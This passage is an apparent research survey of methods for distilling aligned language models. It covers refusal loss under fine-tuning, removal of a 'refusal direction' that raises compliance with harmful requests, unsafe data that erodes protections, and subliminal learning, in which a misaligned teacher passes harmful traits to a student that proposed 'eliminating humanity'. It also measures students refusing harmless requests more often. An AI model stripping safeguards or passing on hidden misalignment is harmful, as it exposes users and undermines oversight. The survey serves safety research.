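where π is the student, sₜ is the prompt with the student's answer up to position t, and γ sets the strength of the teacher's signal. The inner sum includes tokens the student didn't write, so each position compares many alternatives. The student writes its answers only once, which makes ADPA cheaper than on-policy distillation, but the answers become less representative as the student changes.

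A log-ratio can also be high for a token that the aligned teacher would hardly ever write. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 1 percent has a log-ratio of 4.6, much higher than that of "possibly". Restricting the sum to 50 tokens and continuing to train on good answers reduce this problem. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a separate reward model's scores for the student's answers fell once γ went above 3.

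### What the extra detail gains

The researchers also tried a simpler method, which uses forward KL to train the student to match the aligned teacher's probabilities on both the preferred and the rejected answers. ADPA+ applies this method first, then ADPA. The table shows MT-Bench scores for one of their two preference datasets.

| Student | Before | DPO | Matching the teacher | ADPA | ADPA+ | Teacher |
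|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3 500M | 2.54 | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 5.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.29 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.02 | 6.26 |
| Danube2 1.8B | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.40 | 5.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.26 | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.53 | 5.08 | 5.65 |

ADPA+ did best with every student. The two Danube students had the same teacher, and ADPA+ closed about 33 percent of the larger student's gap to it but only 7 percent of the smaller one's. Better signals therefore help small students but don't remove the disadvantage of their size. ADPA alone was less impressive for Llama 2 7B, which scored 4.70 after plain SFT on the preferred answers. The students didn't seem to lose much elsewhere as they improved at chat. Llama 3.2 1B's average over six knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 42.0 to 43.0 with ADPA+, although its score for school maths fell from 6.8 to 5.2.

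The comparison with the earlier teacher mattered most for the smallest students. Students trained without it, simply to favour outputs to which the aligned teacher gave high probability, did worse at every size. On AlpacaEval, they beat students trained with full ADPA 31.6 percent of the time at 500 million parameters, 36.6 percent at 1.8 billion and 46.2 percent at 7 billion. One would expect this if capacity is the problem, since a small student can't copy everything its teacher does and benefits from a signal limited to what preference training changed.

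More detailed rewards also helped. Gao and colleagues used the same log-ratios as rewards for reinforcement learning with PPO. The PPO student beat the ADPA student 27.7 percent of the time when it received one reward per answer, and 40.0 percent of the time when it received one per token.

### Degrees of preference

A label that records only which answer was preferred also omits how strongly it was preferred. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a pair in which one answer is slightly more informative with a pair in which one answer contains harmful content. Standard DPO data records both pairs as "A beats B". The paper's method, Preference-Aligned Distillation (PAD), trains the student to match the strength of the teacher's preference.

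In its simplest form, PAD scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage:

r(y) = log p(y | x) / |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens. The probability that A beats B is then σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), with β set to 10. Suppose the teacher's score is −0.60 for A and −0.83 for B. It prefers A with a probability of 0.91 against 0.09. If B's score were −0.61, the preference would be almost even, at 0.52 against 0.48. A yes-or-no label would be 1 against 0 in both cases.

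The student writes four answers to each prompt, which can be ranked in 24 ways. The teacher and student each assign a probability to every ranking, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Eight answers would have 40,320 rankings, so the researchers handle larger sets in rounds of four.

Familiar wording can inflate these scores, because the teacher may give it a higher probability. "Pros and cons" is more common than "cons and pros" but no better. Gu and colleagues therefore also show the teacher the four answers as a multiple-choice question and record its probability for each letter. The final score gives the multiple-choice result a weight of 0.8 and the original score a weight of 0.2.

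With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student, the student's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 39.5 percent to 43.8 with DPO and 49.6 with PAD. A version of PAD that used only the teacher's most likely ranking reached 46.1, so the teacher's degrees of preference added 3.5 points. Most of PAD's gain depended on the multiple-choice question, without which full PAD reached only 41.6 percent. The useful part of the signal is therefore close to the choice probabilities that Lee and colleagues used for RLAIF.

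The choice of teacher made a much larger difference than the choice of method. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student reached 31.4 percent with DPO and 33.6 with PAD when its teacher was Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma 2 9B as the teacher, it reached 49.4 and 52.0. A developer with a weak teacher should probably replace it before trying a more elaborate loss. Gu and colleagues' example includes a harmful answer, but they tested only chat quality and maths, so it is unclear whether PAD makes students safer.

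Degrees of preference can help even when they don't come from a larger teacher's probabilities. Zhang, Zhou and Cai use their separate preference model to replace the yes-or-no labels in a DPO dataset with probabilities. This worked better than other methods that train on a fixed dataset. It also performed about as well as a form of DPO that keeps generating and labelling new answers, and took about 42 percent less time to train.

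### Adding the teacher to the DPO loss

Distribution-aware DPO (daDPO) keeps the ordinary preference pairs but changes how much each one counts. To DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, Zhang and colleagues add a second penalty for being far from the teacher, which leads to this loss for a pair:

−log σ( β₁ [ log π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋) ] + β₂ [ log π(y₊)/π_te(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π_te(y₋) ] )

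Here π_te is the teacher, y₊ is the teacher's answer and y₋ is the student's. All the probabilities depend on the prompt. If β₂ is zero, this is standard DPO.

At the start of training, the student and the reference model are identical, so the first bracket is zero. Suppose the student gives the teacher's answer a log-probability of −60 and its own −40, while the teacher gives them −30 and −70. The second bracket is (−60 + 30) − (−40 + 70) = −60. With β₂ at 0.01, the margin is −0.6, and the pair gets a weight of 0.65 instead of DPO's usual 0.5. If the teacher's two log-probabilities were only 10 apart, the weight would be 0.57. The student therefore learns most from pairs where the teacher has a strong preference and the student has the opposite one.

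| Student | Test | Distilled SFT | Then DPO | Then daDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MT-Bench | 5.36 | 5.97 | 6.10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaEval win rate | 74.4% | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | MT-Bench | 3.71 | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval win rate | 41.2% | 42.3% | 45.1% |

The improvements over DPO are consistent but small. The AlpacaEval win rates have standard errors of about 1.4 to 1.8 points, so a single difference of under 3 points isn't strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues also tested students made by removing parameters from Vicuna 7B. With 20 percent removed, daDPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from DPO's 50.9 percent to 54.0. With half removed, DPO reached 12.3 percent and daDPO 12.9, both far below the intact model's 65.7.

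The researchers also tried using the teacher as the only reference model. This did better than DPO for the lightly pruned Vicuna. For the heavily pruned one, it tied with DPO on MT-Bench and did worse on the other two tests. They concluded that a student very different from its teacher needs its own earlier version as an anchor.

### Teachers with a different tokenizer

Many of these methods compare probabilities token by token, which fails when the teacher and student divide text differently. One tokenizer might split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and another into "unhelp" and "ful". daDPO avoids this problem because it needs only the probability of a whole answer, but it loses the token-level detail.

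Cross-Tokenizer Preference Distillation (*CTPD*; Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of that detail. It divides each answer into the shortest stretches of characters that begin and end at a token boundary in both models. In the example, the whole word is one stretch. If the teacher gives its two tokens log-probabilities of −1.0 and −0.5, its total is −1.5. If the student gives its own two tokens −0.7 and −1.1, its total is −1.8. The two totals can be compared even though none of the tokens match.

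CTPD then weights each stretch, again by comparing two versions of the teacher, one trained with ordinary DPO and the other with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. A stretch gets more weight in a preferred answer, and less in a rejected one, if the ordinary version gives it a much higher probability than the swapped version does. The weights range from about 0.6 to 4.5 in preferred answers, so training concentrates on the stretches that seem to account for the preference.

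With CTPD, a Llama 3.1 8B student with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher averaged 67.4 over six benchmarks, compared with 65.6 with DPO. A Llama 3.2 1B student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 43.3, compared with 41.7. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so these scores are weak evidence about chat preferences or refusal. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to a test of alignment, the smaller student scored 46.3 with CTPD and 41.8 with DPO, but its general knowledge score didn't improve.

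CTPD uses the teacher as its reference model. This helped the 8-billion-parameter student, which averaged only 65.3 when it was its own reference. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite when they trained Llama 3.2 1B with a Qwen teacher: DPO with the student as reference did slightly better. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the CTPD comparison with the 1-billion-parameter student. For a very small student, it is probably safer to keep its own earlier version as at least part of the reference, as daDPO does.

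### Whether to align or distil first

ADPA aligns a large model and then distils it, whereas the Zephyr recipe fine-tunes a student on a teacher's answers and then aligns the student. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that alignment must come first. Distillation tends to preserve a model's common behaviours and lose its rare ones. If the distilled model then becomes the reference for preference training, they argue, the student can't easily recover what it has lost. In the 2026 conference version, they describe the problem as the reference model's limited coverage.

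When the student writes the training answers, as in on-policy distillation, a judge will almost never have the chance to reward a kind of answer that the student gives once in a million attempts.

How hard it is for preference training to make a rare answer likely depends heavily on β, which sets how strongly the trained model is kept close to the reference model. In the formula behind DPO, the best model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a one-in-a-million chance and a mediocre one a 50 percent chance. With β at 0.7, the good answer's reward must be 9.2 higher than the mediocre one's for the two to become equally likely, compared with only 1.3 higher when β is 0.1. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, preference training can't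 recover it at any β.

DPO has a related weakness, because it measures the student's progress from the reference model's starting point. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −10. The student has to close a gap of 20 before the two answers are equally likely. With β at 0.7, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to below 0.05 after the student has closed about a fifth of the gap, so learning from the pair nearly stops while the student still strongly favours the rejected answer. With β at 0.1, the weight is still 0.12 when the gap closes. Cha and Cho describe the training signal for such pairs as vanishing, but every pair starts with the same weight, so this happens only as training proceeds.

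### Experiments on the order

Cha and Cho first tested the argument on points in a plane instead of text. A Gaussian mixture with eight clusters of points stood for the full range of behaviour. A broad model could represent six clusters, and a compact model distilled from it could represent only three or four. The goal of alignment was to produce points from one particular cluster, and a reward function gave higher scores to points near its centre.

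The researchers compared aligning the compact, already distilled model with aligning the broad model and then distilling it to the same compact size. Across 20 runs of each setting, aligning first consistently gave higher rewards and more points in the right cluster, with PPO, DPO and another reinforcement learning algorithm. Longer training didn't make up for distilling first. Before alignment, the broad model already produced more than twice as many top-scoring points as the three-cluster model, and training widened this advantage. When DPO used a fixed set of pairs instead of new samples, aligning first still did better, but its results were no longer more stable than those from distilling first.

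The language-model test used the SmolLM2 family. The researchers used the 1.7-billion-parameter model to represent the full range of behaviour, trained a 360-million-parameter model on its text to serve as the broad model, and distilled that into a 135-million-parameter model. The reward was higher for text to which a separate target model assigned higher probability. Averaged over three runs, aligning the 360-million-parameter model before distilling it gave higher rewards than distilling first and then aligning the 135-million-parameter model, with both PPO and DPO. With DPO, distilling first preserved slightly more of the original range of text.

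This evidence is weaker than that from the clusters. When alignment came first, the aligned model was nearly three times as large, so its size may explain the advantage as well as its coverage does. The target model had learned from text sampled at a low temperature, which favours the broad model's most typical output, so the experiment barely tested whether rare behaviour could be recovered. Every text began with the same prompt, "The", and β was 0.7, which strongly constrains the model to stay close to the reference model. Cha and Cho call for tests with larger models, real prompts and human preferences.

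### Why distilling first can still work

Cha and Cho criticise aligning a model after distillation and cite Zephyr as an example, yet DPO raised Zephyr's MT-Bench score after distilled SFT. Zhang and colleagues also used this order, and standard DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate of their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student by 4.5 points, but that of their 0.5-billion-parameter student by only 1.1 points. These results rule out the claim that alignment must always come first, but they don't refute the argument about rare behaviours.

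Zephyr did not have most of the conditions that cause the problem. Its student was a 7-billion-parameter model with its own broad pretraining, and fine-tuning it on a teacher's answers probably removed much less than training a small network entirely on another model's text would. Its preferred answers came from a pool of other models, so the student could learn from good answers without first producing them. The student also already showed the target behaviour, ordinary helpfulness, after SFT. Zephyr's results therefore don't show whether DPO could have restored a behaviour that the student had almost stopped showing.

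ADPA offers more practical support for aligning the large model first. Gao and colleagues used the same preference data to train students directly and to align their teachers, and the students learned more from the aligned teachers than from the data directly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the teachers also provided a more detailed signal. Still, a developer who has a large model's weights and wants several small models has good reason to align the large one first, because one round of preference training can then serve them all.

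Distilling first remains the practical choice when the teacher's owner provides only text. The developer can check for lost behaviours by sampling a few thousand answers from the student before preference training. If the desired behaviour is rare, written examples of it will probably help more than further comparisons between answers that all lack it.

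## Whether refusals and safe behaviour survive distillation

A student can lack refusals after distillation because it never learned them from the teacher or because it lost the ones it had. Zephyr is an example of the first problem. It started as a base model, and its developers said they hadn't considered safety. Many developers now start from a small model that has already been trained to refuse, so they also have to worry about the second problem.

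A student can learn refusals from written answers if the prompts call for them, as Olmo 3's safety scores after supervised fine-tuning showed. But *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang et al., 2026) cites Jahan and Sun (2025) and Zhang et al. (2025) as evidence that training on an aligned teacher's answers may produce a less safe student.

### Losing refusals on harmless data

The clearest test of whether a student keeps its own refusals comes from *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026). It used three students of 2 to 3 billion parameters that could already refuse harmful requests, each with a larger teacher from the same family. The students were trained on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions with reference answers that contained nothing meant to teach or undo refusal.

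Half of the training loss was ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, and the other half was forward KL to the teacher's probabilities. The researchers varied the prompt format. The chat format uses special markers to show where each turn begins and who is speaking, while the plain format presents the same instruction as ordinary text under a heading. They tested every student in the chat format because people normally use these models that way.

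The table gives each student's attack success rate (ASR) in percent, so lower is safer.

| Student | Test | Before | Fine-tuned only, chat | Distilled, chat | Distilled, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.18 | 22.50 | 39.75 | 29.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 28.71 | 30.86 | 27.36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.56 | 13.25 | 19.56 | 14.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 53.18 | 51.36 | 19.18 |
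| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.69 | 31.94 | 30.81 | 17.81 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 41.67 | 40.99 | 34.93 |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe on both tests, but how much less safe depended on the test. Llama's rate more than tripled on HarmBench but rose by only 4 points on SORRY-Bench, while Gemma's rate more than tripled on SORRY-Bench but rose by 8 points on HarmBench. A developer who ran only one test could easily have missed most of the loss in safety.

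Much of this loss also occurs without distillation. Fine-tuning on the reference answers, with no teacher, did about as much harm as distillation to Qwen on both tests and to Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Adding the teacher caused a large extra loss only in Llama's HarmBench score.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that refusal is closely tied to the chat markers. During safety training, a model learns to refuse harmful requests between those markers. It then sees thousands of examples in which the same markers lead straight to a helpful answer, and the association weakens. This fits the earlier finding that refusal often depends on the first few words of an answer, because a small change in how the student opens its turn could have a large effect. With chat formatting, the attack success rate against Llama rose sharply early in training, so stopping sooner may not prevent much of the loss of refusals.

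### Does the student's format cause the loss?

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the format of the student's prompts is the main cause. To test this, they gave the student and the teacher the same instructions in different formats. The table shows the change in attack success rate (ASR), in percentage points.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
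|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +17.63 | +0.64 | +2.69 | +3.14 |
| Plain | Chat | −0.74 | −0.36 | +0.94 | +0.86 |
| Chat | Plain | +1.26 | +1.61 | +1.19 | +2.29 |
| Chat | Chat | +27.57 | +4.14 | +8.00 | +35.32 |

Their argument relies on the middle two rows, where using the chat format for the student alone did slightly more harm than using it for the teacher alone. But the gap between those rows is at most 2 points, and the large losses all appear when the two formats match. If the student's format were the main cause, most of Gemma's 35-point loss should have appeared in the third row, but the loss there was 2.29 points. Llama also lost 17.63 points on HarmBench when neither model used the chat format. The results fit better with the explanation that matching formats cause the losses, with the strongest effect when both models use the chat format.

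The third row is also odd because those students still received ordinary fine-tuning in the chat format, as half of their loss. At full strength, that fine-tuning took Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 53.18 percent, but with a plain-format teacher the rate was only 18.33 percent. The mismatched teacher seems to have protected the student, perhaps because its probabilities counteracted the reference answers, so that the student changed less overall. The crossed comparison reports only safety scores, so it doesn't show whether those students also learned less about the task.

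More generally, some of the plain format's apparent protection may reflect that training in this format had little effect of any kind on how the student behaves in a chat. Budathoki and colleagues measured usefulness by how much an answer's wording overlapped with that of a reference answer. By this measure, Gemma's average rose from 22.35 to 30.18 with chat-format distillation but only to 23.63 with the plain format.

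The researchers reject this explanation because the plain-format Llama student was less useful than one fine-tuned in the chat format, yet complied with more HarmBench requests (29.81 percent against 22.50). But the 29.81 percent result is fragile. The rate was only 12.56 percent, almost the same as before training, when they used reverse KL instead of forward KL. It fell to 23.06 percent when they put half of the training examples in the chat format, which should have raised it. When they removed the markers for the start and end of text at test time, the student complied with 17.50 percent of requests, compared with 16.38 percent for the original model.

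In plain-format tests, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose from 19.92 percent before training to 40.99 percent after plain-format distillation. Qwen's rose from 44.92 to 57.65 percent, slightly higher than for the student distilled in the chat format. Plain-format training therefore weakened refusals, but the damage was largest in the format the student had trained in. Exceptions include Llama on HarmBench, where the plain-format student became slightly safer in the plain format.

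Budathoki and colleagues recommend training in the plain format and deploying in the chat format when safety is the priority. This could help a company that controls how users reach its model, but it protects much less once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can choose the format.

The researchers also computed a "refusal direction" for each student, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Plain-format distillation left this direction almost unchanged, with a similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means no change. After chat-format distillation, the similarity was between 0.53 and 0.75. The researchers measured this on chat-format prompts, so we don't know whether plain-format distillation changed the direction on plain-format prompts.

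In a small test with 40 harmful prompts, adding the original direction back to the plain-format students reduced their attack success rate (ASR) to 5 percent for Llama and zero for the other two. Removing the direction from the chat-format students raised Gemma's ASR from 25 to 62.5 percent and Qwen's from 20 to 55 percent. Llama's ASR fell, but only because many of its answers had become repetitive or irrelevant. The direction therefore affects refusal, although 40 prompts are too few to measure the effect precisely.

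These results all come from one harmless dataset and from training that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The researchers left out safety examples on purpose to isolate the effect of format. A developer who wants to keep a student's refusals should probably include harmful requests with good refusals from the start.

### Refusals that last through later training

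Even if a student model learns to refuse from its teacher, the next round of training can remove those refusals, as it can after ordinary safety training. Shang and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a teacher whose safety training had started much earlier.

Shang and colleagues used SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, as the teacher. Its developers had rephrased moderately unsafe web pages in the pretraining data with more context, and turned the most harmful ones into educational articles and into dialogues containing refusals. Shang and colleagues call the result "native safety", meaning safe behaviour that a model acquires in pretraining and that survives later fine-tuning. Few developers can afford to repeat this process for every model, so the researchers tested whether distillation could pass on the safe behaviour.

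The first student was SmolLM2, a model the same size as SafeLM but with ordinary pretraining. It generated continuations of prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and SafeLM supplied probabilities for each token. The loss was reverse KL over the student's most probable tokens. To keep the student useful, the researchers combined this loss with ordinary fine-tuning on chat and safety examples, giving the distillation loss a weight of 0.7.

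They then fine-tuned each model for one pass on school maths problems and measured how much its refusals weakened. The table gives average ASR on four sets of harmful requests and average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. All the models had the same ordinary safety training.

| Model | ASR before maths training | ASR after | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |
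| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from an ordinary safe teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |

The maths training raised the on-policy student's ASR by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for ordinary safety training. The student kept its general accuracy, although SafeLM, its teacher, was close to guessing on some tests. SafeLM scored 26.56 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25 percent. A model can evidently be useful for teaching refusal even if it is a very poor assistant, although teachers are usually chosen for their general ability.

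Before the maths training, every model in the table looked safe. The student trained on SafeLM's text complied with 0.31 percent of harmful requests, fewer than the student with ordinary safety training. A developer who tested it then would have had no warning that it would end up slightly worse after the maths training.

Shang and colleagues attribute the failure to the text the student was trained on. SafeLM's continuations are mostly safe, so a student trained on them learns to continue safe passages but gets little practice at stopping once it has begun something harmful. When the student trains on its own text, it sometimes begins something harmful, and the teacher corrects it at that point by giving the next harmful word a low probability.

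To check this, the researchers found places where the original SmolLM2 wrote harmful words while continuing harmful prompts, then measured how training had changed the probability of those words. On-policy distillation reduced that probability almost as much as safety pretraining had, and much more than off-policy distillation did. Ordinary safety training had little effect. The comparison is somewhat biased toward on-policy distillation, because the five words the researchers show are ones that both it and safety pretraining suppressed strongly.

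The direction of KL is another possible explanation, because the off-policy student trained with forward KL and the on-policy student with reverse KL. Reverse KL is well suited to suppressing harmful continuations, which the student favours and the teacher avoids. The Cambridge study of on-policy and off-policy learning found that the direction of KL mattered more than the source of the text, though it measured accuracy on ordinary tasks. Training a student on its own text with forward KL would help separate the two explanations.

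The teacher mattered as well as the method. On-policy distillation from a teacher with ordinary safety training gave no lasting benefit, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 15.82 percent after the maths training. A student apparently can't learn more durable refusals from a teacher that doesn't have them.

### Larger students and harsher tests

SafeLM could also teach larger models from another family. Because SafeLM and Llama have different tokenizers, Shang and colleagues used a method that, like CTPD, lines up matching stretches of text. The method then compares token probabilities directly for tokens in both vocabularies and by rank for the rest.

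With this method, the maths training raised the ASR of a 3-billion-parameter Llama student by 9.87 points, compared with 18.19 points with ordinary safety training. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the increases were 11.42 and 16.19 points, respectively. General accuracy was about the same for the smaller student and 2.4 points higher for the larger one. A cruder method, which paired tokens by position, gave the 3-billion-parameter student a higher ASR than ordinary safety training did, at 23.58 percent compared with 18.74 percent.

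These gains are smaller than for SmolLM2 and not uniform. On JailbreakBench, one of the four sets of harmful requests, the larger Llama student complied with 18 percent of requests after the maths training, compared with 15 percent for the model with ordinary safety training.

The protection fades as more unsafe data is added. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the maths data with unsafe questions and answers, the distilled SmolLM2 student complied with 51.0 percent of a separate set of unsafe requests, compared with 57.4 percent for the ordinary student. At 20 percent and above, the two differed little. SafeLM itself complied with 23.2 percent when a fifth of the data was unsafe, so much of its resistance hadn't passed to the student. Distillation from SafeLM therefore gives some protection against accidental damage but very little against someone determined to remove the refusals.

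In a further test, the text-only teacher helped a 3-billion-parameter student that also takes images. Fine-tuning on science questions raised the attack success rate from zero to 33.26 percent for a version with ordinary safety training, and from zero to 8.82 percent for the distilled version. The distilled version had also trained on general visual data, so the teacher may not account for the whole difference.

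Shang and colleagues also tried to make Zephyr lack hazardous knowledge instead of refusing to share it, by distilling from a teacher whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data. After fine-tuning on maths, the distilled Zephyr's score on a test of hazardous biology rose only from 31.32 to 31.97 percent. A common method of removing knowledge directly gave a lower score at first, but it rose from 28.07 to 36.25 percent. But the distilled model did much worse at maths, scoring 17.89 percent against 32.45.

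To copy the approach, a developer needs a safety-pretrained teacher, its token probabilities and the prompts from its safety data. Shang and colleagues had only one such teacher. Their main safety tests also used only harmful requests, so they can't measure whether a student has started to refuse harmless ones.

### Teaching a written policy

A model can also be its own teacher. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's behaviour with and without a written safety policy in its prompt, then trains the model to behave as if the policy were always there. This is useful when a company or regulator has written new rules but nobody has collected examples of following them.

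PolicyAlign has three steps:

1. A strong model reads the policy and writes a varied set of requests that would violate it.
2. The model answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. The software keeps the requests where the policy makes the most difference.
3. The student answers the remaining requests without seeing the policy. The teacher reads the same answers with the policy in its prompt, and training reduces the reverse KL between their probabilities.

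The score in the second step compares the two answers from the student's point of view:

s(x) = ℓ(y_S | x) − ℓ(y_T | x)

Here y_S is the answer without the policy, y_T is the answer with it, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to an answer. If ℓ is −0.5 for the student's own answer and −2.0 for the policy-guided answer, the score is 1.5. If ℓ for the policy-guided answer is −0.7 instead, the score is only 0.2, which suggests that the student already behaves much as the policy requires. On one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), choosing requests by this score instead of at random raised the share the student resisted from 74 to 88 percent.

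The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The ASR is averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and two sets of jailbreaks. XSTest measures how often the model fully answers harmless requests that look dangerous, such as one about killing a computer program. The last column averages the scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Version | ASR | XSTest, answered | General accuracy |
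|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.52% | 94.4% | 43.79% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.29% | 85.2% | 44.86% |
| Fine-tuned on safe answers | 8.03% | 81.6% | 38.04% |
| PolicyAlign | 6.95% | 88.8% | 44.58% |

Fine-tuning on safe answers from the stronger model that had also written the requests made the student nearly as safe as PolicyAlign did. But the fine-tuned student refused more harmless requests and lost almost 6 points of general accuracy. PolicyAlign's training signal came from the student's own model family and was about the student's own text, so the student probably picked up less unrelated style. The methods ranked in the same order for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

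PolicyAlign still made all three models refuse more harmless requests than they originally had. The share they answered fell by 2 percentage points for Llama and by about 6 for each Qwen model.

The trained student was much safer than the original model with the policy in its prompt, even though the method trains the student to copy the prompted model. Shang and colleagues argue that a student trained by this kind of method can't be safer than its prompted teacher, but PolicyAlign's teacher improves as the student does, because its parameters are a moving average of the student's. Training requests are also easier than jailbreaks. A prompted teacher that handles direct requests well can give a good training signal on them, and the student may apply what it learns to harder cases.

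Two earlier methods rely on the same idea. Context distillation, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021, trains a model to give the same output probabilities without a long prompt requesting good behaviour as it gives with one. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, has a reasoning model produce examples with a safety specification in its prompt, then removes the specification and trains the model to recall and apply it in its reasoning. PolicyAlign differs from basic context distillation mainly in that the student writes the text and the method selects the requests where the policy matters most.

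Wu and colleagues also tried policies for law, finance and medicine. On one finance benchmark, the average harmfulness of answers, rated by a judge from 1 to 5, fell from 4.29 to 2.21. The model still answered 99.3 percent of harmless finance requests, compared with 85.6 percent after fine-tuning on safe answers. All the tests were single-turn and text-only, and the policies were clear enough for the teacher to use. The teacher would be less reliable with a long or contradictory policy.

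### Models distilled without permission

In 2026 the loss of safeguards became part of the dispute over distilling proprietary models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models. Its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argued that models made this way were "unlikely to retain" protections against uses such as developing biological weapons, and *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeated the concern in October. OpenAI told US lawmakers that safeguards often disappear when another developer copies a model's capabilities. Its November post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, also treats distillation as a safety issue. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for such developers, warned more cautiously in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can copy capabilities "without necessarily replicating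 the accompanying safety measures".

The White House made a different accusation, which concerned the deliberate removal of protections rather than a failure to copy them. According to Digital Policy Alert, its science and technology office issued a memorandum on distillation on 23 April. As quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the memorandum warned that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they produce.

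The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) joined the dispute in September with an advisory accusing six Chinese companies. Its summary focuses on copied capabilities and lower development costs. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique.

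Anthropic's February announcement gives the number of exchanges and the skills they targeted, but doesn't report refusal rates for the resulting models. The experiments above didn't test those models, so they are only indirect evidence about the claim.

Zephyr supports the idea that a student doesn't learn to refuse when its training data rarely calls for it. Anthropic reported that the three companies mainly sought skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. Data for those skills probably contains few refusals. Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that such data could also weaken refusals the student already had. But they found much the same loss after fine-tuning without a teacher, and their distillation runs used token probabilities from openly available models. The risk comes from the training data and method, and a company that distils its own model can face it too.

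Shang and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence here because both students that learned from SafeLM used its token probabilities and also had ordinary safety training, so the results don't show how well refusals transfer through text alone. After the maths training, the student trained on SafeLM's text was only slightly less safe than the one with ordinary safety training alone, which many legitimately built models rely on.

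A developer can also add refusals after distillation. PolicyAlign made its general safety improvements in 50 training updates, using a written policy and requests generated by a strong model. If a distilled model lacks refusals, its developer may have left them out deliberately or not made the effort to add them. The experiments can't show which, so they provide no evidence for the White House's claim about intent.

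Some safeguards are outside the model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor accounts, block suspicious requests and check answers before users see them. Training a student on the teacher's answers cannot transfer those systems. The claim that distillation loses safeguards is therefore right about this kind of protection, but it applies equally to any model whose weights people can download and run themselves.

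## Traits a student picks up from unrelated training data

A teacher can change a student's behaviour even through text that appears unrelated to the change. The effect may be harmless, such as a preference for owls, or it may alter how the student weighs human safety against profit.

### Learning a preference from numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in April 2026. Their best-known experiment had four steps:

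1. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that made it love owls.
2. They asked this teacher to continue short sequences of numbers. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues with 654, 823 and 571.
3. They threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
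4. They fine-tuned a student on the remaining replies. The student was the same model as the teacher, without the owl prompt.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60 percent of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named it 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the change. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

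A student trained by a misaligned teacher also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity. Cloud and colleagues warned that a model that is misaligned at any stage of development could pass the misalignment to later versions through the data it generates.

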